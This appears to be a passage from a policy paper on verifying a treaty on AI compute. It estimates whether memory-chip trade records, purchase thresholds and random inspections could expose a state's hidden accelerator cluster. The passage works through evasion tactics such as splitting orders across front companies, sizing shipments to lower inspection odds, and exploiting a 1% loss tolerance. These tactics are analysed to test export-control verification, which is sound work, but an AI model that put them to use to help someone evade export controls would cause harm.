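Many of these problems come from trying to record everything. A narrower rule could cover only large purchases and bulk resales, leaving out small retail sales. Distributors, module makers, brokers and refurbishers would have to report any customer whose purchases passed a threshold, such as 1,000 modules or the equivalent in loose chips, and the customer's declared use.

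Under a similar rule, US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to stay under the limit is a crime. Banks file around 20 million of these reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up. A threshold for memory would need to be high enough to keep the number of reports manageable.

If 5,000 companies worldwide crossed the reporting threshold each year, an inspectorate that carried out as many checks as BIS did in 2025 could visit all of them in less than three years. It could reach the doubtful ones much sooner by starting with those that had no obvious use for so much memory. The reports would also have to cover bulk transfers that are not sales, such as a ministry moving memory out of its retired servers.

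The obvious way around the rule would be to split purchases. A front company that wanted 20,000 server modules could make 21 purchases of fewer than 1,000 from different sellers. To detect this, the inspectorate would have to add up each customer's purchases across all sellers, so every seller would have to record smaller sales too and hand over the totals. The buyer could then use 21 front companies instead. If the threshold applied to each quarter separately, six would be enough over a year. An annual threshold would bring the number back to 21, but a government can easily register that many.

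The narrower rule would still be an improvement. Someone buying 20,000 modules from a broker would need a convincing story or a network of front companies, and either would leave traces that an informant or a bank could connect. The rule would also cost much less than a record of every chip, and it could apply from the start to stock already on the market, because it doesn't depend on when the memory was made or whether it has an identifying number.

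The rule would be weakest against a buyer with a good reason to purchase in bulk. A large cloud company could order 500,000 modules, install 480,000 in declared data centres and pass 20,000 to the state. Its purchase report would be truthful and would look normal. Inspectors would have to compare the order with what the company had installed, and would notice the missing 4% only if their count was accurate enough. The amount of memory a hidden cluster needs determines whether they could set the threshold low enough and count accurately enough.

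## How much memory a hidden cluster needs, set against the trade

Take a hidden cluster of 50,000 accelerators, each with 128 GB of ordinary DRAM, the amount NVIDIA planned for the Rubin CPX. Together they need:

50,000 × 128 GB = 6.4 million GB

A common DDR5 or GDDR7 chip holds 2 GB, so the builder has to get 3.2 million chips, or 1,600 reels of 2,000. How far the purchase stands out depends on how much memory normally moves through the same channel in the same period:

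share = accelerators × memory per accelerator ÷ flow through the channel

This counts only the memory on the accelerators. NVIDIA's DGX H100 server has 2 TB of DDR5 for its eight accelerators, so 6,250 of these servers would need another 12.8 million GB. TrendForce (2026) reports that new AI servers are moving from one ordinary processor for every eight accelerators to one for every four or fewer, which raises the need for server memory. The figures below leave server memory out because a builder trying to stay unnoticed could install much less. For a cluster equipped like NVIDIA's servers, the figures should be about three times as high.

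### World output

TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites a figure from Taiwan's Commercial Times of about 40 exabytes, or 40 billion GB, for world DRAM capacity in 2026. The cluster would take 0.016% of that, or about 84 minutes of world production.

DRAM revenue gives a rough check on the newspaper's figure of 40 billion GB a year. Makers earned $192.6 billion from DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* gives the research firm Counterpoint's average price for that quarter as $1.90 per gigabit, or $15.20 per GB. Dividing the revenue by this price gives 12.7 billion GB for the quarter, or about 51 billion GB a year. This is about a quarter more than the newspaper's figure, but it only lowers the cluster's share from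 0.016% to 0.013%.

The price of the memory would not stop a government either. TechRadar reports that the contract price of a 2 GB DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. That raises the cost of 3.2 million chips from $28 million to $154 million. At the draft treaty's valuation of about $31,000 per H100, 50,000 accelerators would cost about $1.6 billion, ten times as much as the memory.

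A Chinese builder might buy only from CXMT, which would make the relevant supply smaller. Evertiq lists revenue for six makers, not including CXMT, and their sum is about $19 billion short of the quarter's total. Most of the difference is probably CXMT's revenue. At the average price, $19 billion would buy 1.2 billion GB, and the cluster would need about 0.5% of that.

If CXMT made the chips secretly for the state, no purchase would appear anywhere. At 900 dies per wafer, with 90% of them working, 3.2 million chips need fewer than 4,000 wafers. A plant that processes 100,000 wafers a month could make them in little more than a day, so inspectors at the factory would have to notice that about a day's output was missing.

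### The module trade

Memory is more likely to be diverted from independent module makers than from the memory makers' largest contracts, because module makers sell to many customers through many resellers. TrendForce reports revenue but not gigabytes, so estimating the volume requires assuming a price. At $3 per GB, the $13.3 billion of modules sold in 2024 held about 4.4 billion GB, and the cluster would need 0.14% of that.

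The $3 assumption is reasonable for 2024 but far too low for 2026. If buyers again spent the $21.2 billion that 蘇 reports for 2025, but paid $15.20 per GB, they would get only 1.4 billion GB, and the cluster's share would rise to 0.46%. Futuresource Consulting's count of 15.3 million modules in the first quarter of 2026 suggests an even smaller trade. At an assumed 16 GB each, that is about 980 million GB a year, of which the cluster would take 0.65%.

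So the shortage makes the same purchase three to five times as conspicuous as it would have been in 2024. The purchase is still less than 1% of the trade, and the added visibility will disappear if memory becomes plentiful again.

### GDDR

Published DRAM totals don't separate out GDDR, so its volume needs an assumption too. If manufacturers build 40 million graphics cards a year with 12 GB each and 20 million game consoles with 16 GB each, they would use 800 million GB of GDDR, or 2% of world DRAM output. The cluster would take 0.8% of that GDDR, more than five times its share of the 2024 module trade. If GDDR were 5% of world DRAM output, the cluster's share would fall to about 0.3%.

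The table varies the size of the cluster and the time its builder takes to buy the memory. It uses 40 billion GB a year for world output, 4.4 billion for modules and 800 million for GDDR.

| Channel and buying period | 1,000 accelerators | 50,000 accelerators | 200,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DRAM, one year | 0.0003% | 0.016% | 0.064% |
| Modules, one quarter | 0.012% | 0.58% | 2.3% |
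| Modules, one year | 0.003% | 0.14% | 0.58% |
| Modules, three years | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| GDDR, one quarter | 0.06% | 3.2% | 12.8% |
| GDDR, one year | 0.016% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| GDDR, three years | 0.005% | 0.27% | 1.1% |

### When a purchase becomes noticeable

Someone watching only total DRAM shipments has to distinguish a hidden cluster's memory purchase from normal changes in the total. TechRadar reports that shipments rose by about 4% in the third quarter of 2026, which analysts treated as hardly any growth. 4% of a quarter's shipments is about 500 million GB, enough for more than 75 clusters of 50,000 accelerators.

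If a channel's volume normally moves by 5% from one quarter to the next, the only purchase in the table that clearly exceeds this is GDDR for 200,000 accelerators in a single quarter. A purchase made in one quarter reaches 5% of the channel's volume at about 78,000 accelerators for GDDR and 433,000 for modules. Spread over three years, even GDDR for 900,000 accelerators would stay below 5%.

An agreement would need to catch far smaller clusters, of 1,000 accelerators or fewer. In the example, 1,000 accelerators need 64,000 memory chips, or 32 reels. These cost about $3 million at September 2026 prices, which is too little to show up in any market statistic.

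An inspector with access to sellers' records is more likely to spot the purchase, because they can compare it with one company's needs instead of the whole market. GDDR differs most from DDR in this comparison. The example cluster's memory would supply 400,000 graphics cards with 16 GB each, and a buyer without 400,000 graphics processors would stand out. The same quantity of DDR5 would supply 400,000 laptops with 16 GB each, or make 100,000 server modules of 64 GB each, and thousands of companies have an ordinary reason to buy some of those.

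Memory makers also have a commercial reason to closely check a large GDDR order from an unfamiliar buyer. A gigabyte of GDDR7 takes 1.7 times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, according to TrendForce. Making 6.4 million GB of GDDR7 would therefore use capacity that could make about 11 million GB of standard DRAM, which customers were competing to buy in 2026.

Two things weaken the case for relying on GDDR. Mid-range AI chips mainly use it, according to TrendForce, so as honest companies buy more of these chips, more large GDDR orders will come from outside the gaming trade. The builder may also be able to avoid GDDR by using LPDDR, as Qualcomm's AI200 does. TrendForce forecasts 1.07 billion phones for 2026. If they have 8 GB of LPDDR each, again an assumption, they use about 8.6 billion GB, and a year's purchases for the cluster would be 0.07% of that. A state designing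 its own processor would presumably consider this when choosing the memory.

### What a 1% tolerance would hide

Under the US rule on HBM, missing memory raises a red flag only if it exceeds 1% of a consignment. The same 1% of the 2024 module trade is 44 million GB, enough for about seven clusters of 50,000 accelerators or a single cluster of nearly 350,000. At the smaller volume implied by the 2026 module count, 1% would still be enough for one and a half clusters of 50,000.

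That calculation treats the whole trade as a single account, but inspectors would balance each company's books separately. A company could lose 6.4 million GB without exceeding 1% of its volume only if it handled at least 640 million GB, or about 14% of the 2024 trade. Kingston, with 66%, was the only module maker large enough. The second-largest had about 5%, so it could hide roughly a third of the cluster's memory in a year. A company with 1% of the trade could hide 7% of the cluster's memory.

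The tolerance is therefore most dangerous at a few very large companies, or when many small ones cooperate. The companies outside TrendForce's 2024 ranking together had 17% of the trade, just enough to supply the cluster if every one of them lost the full 1%. A conspiracy of that size seems unlikely to stay secret. But if the tolerance resets each year, a company could lose 1% every year, and the second-largest module maker could supply the whole cluster alone over three years.

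Inspectors could respond by limiting the cumulative loss in gigabytes as well as the percentage. If no company could have more than 100,000 GB unexplained over any three years, the builder would need at least 64 companies. But Kingston would then have to account for the memory it handled in that time to within about 0.001%, which no factory that scraps and reworks chips could do. A workable limit would have to be higher than 100,000 GB but lower than the percentage limit alone allows, with more frequent stock counts at the largest companies.

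A cloud company's inventory raises the same problem. If an operator has a million servers with 640 GB each, a 1% counting error could hide the cluster's memory. Checking serial numbers would help here, because the modules are still intact and most belong to one owner.

A yearly reporting threshold of 1,000 modules would apply to large purchases even if the books contained no errors. The example cluster needs 100,000 modules of 64 GB each, so its builder would need 101 front companies to keep every buyer below the threshold. A cluster of 200,000 accelerators would require 401 front companies, but one of 1,000 accelerators would require only three.

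### The odds of meeting a random check

Suppose an international inspectorate checked memory shipments entirely at random, at BIS's 2024 rate for China and Hong Kong, which the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General put at 174 in 1,786,369, and the builder received the 3.2 million chips in 1,000 shipments of 3,200. The chance of at least one check would be:

1 − (1 − 174 ÷ 1,786,369)^1,000 ≈ 9%

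The result varies a lot by year. BIS's 2022 rate, 62 checks in about 2 million exports, gives 3%, while the 2023 rate gives 12%. BIS would have needed about 1,240 checks in China and Hong Kong to reach an even chance in 2024, seven times as many as it selected.

The builder can also change the odds by dividing the chips into larger or smaller shipments. The chance falls below 1% with 80 shipments of 40,000 chips each, and rises to 14% with 1,600 shipments of one reel each. Random selection therefore favours a builder who uses a few large shipments, although an official choosing by hand would be likely to pick a $1.9 million shipment to an unknown company.

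BIS prefers to check shipments that look risky. If this made a diverted shipment ten times as likely to get a visit as an average one, the chance of at least one visit among the 1,000 would rise from 9% to 62%. Previous violations, a newly registered buyer or an order too large for the buyer's business could all make a visit more likely.

Falsified papers lower the chance of detection. If the builder uses established companies and plausible product descriptions, diverted shipments may look safer than average. If they are selected for visits at a tenth of the average rate, the chance drops to 1%. Nobody has measured either multiplier for DRAM, so 62% and 1% are not forecasts, but the range shows that choosing the right shipments matters more than modestly increasing the number of visits.

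A visit may also miss a diversion, because the front company could keep enough chips in its warehouse to match the shipment the officer came to see. If officers recognised a diversion only half the time, the 9% chance of a check would become about a 5% chance of detection. But one successful visit could expose many shipments. If 20 front companies received 50 shipments each, an officer who identified one as a front could trace all 50 of its shipments, and perhaps find a bank account or director it shared with the other 19.

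### How long recovery would take

The builder might try to avoid new purchases by taking memory from graphics cards. At the pace of the one workshop with a published count, about 4,000 cards a month, and with 12 chips of 2 GB on each card, that would take:

3.2 million ÷ (4,000 × 12) ≈ 67 months

That is more than five and a half years, assuming every chip survives. If a fifth failed, the work would take nearly seven years. Ten such workshops would finish in about seven months with no failures, or about eight at that failure rate. One workshop would need about 40 days for a cluster of 1,000 accelerators.

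The large case makes little economic sense. It would take about 267,000 RTX 4090s or, if the builder needed standard GDDR7, 200,000 RTX 5090s. The 5090s would cost about $1 billion at $5,000 each. The builder would also be left with 200,000 working processors, and would do better to use the cards for AI directly, as the Chinese workshops' customers do.

Retired servers are a quicker source. At 256 GB each, 25,000 of them contain the 6.4 million GB. Reconext plans capacity in Penang to recycle 800,000 chips a month. A plant of that size could remove 6.4 million GB of DDR4, in 1 GB chips, in eight months, but DDR4 would suit only the servers that house the accelerators.

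### The processors

The builder of a hidden cluster also needs 50,000 processors, which are much harder to conceal in the trade than the memory. If the industry makes 10 million AI accelerators a year, an assumed round number, the cluster would take 0.5% of them, about 30 times its share of world DRAM. An inspector who can track the processors will usually learn more from them than from the memory.

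Splitting the cluster up helps the builder with both. Scher and Thiergart think ten sites of 5,000 accelerators could share one training run. Each site would need 640,000 GB of memory, and a different, unrelated buyer could place the order for each. Each order would be 0.014% of a year's module trade, or 0.08% of a year's GDDR.

Memory records are more useful when inspectors suspect that processors are missing. If an undeclared plant could have made 50,000 processors, inspectors would know roughly how much memory to look for, and they might be able to infer the type from the processor's design. They could then concentrate on buyers of that type who had no known product to put it in. This might leave a few dozen companies to question if the memory were GDDR, but could still leave thousands if it were DDR5 or LPDDR.
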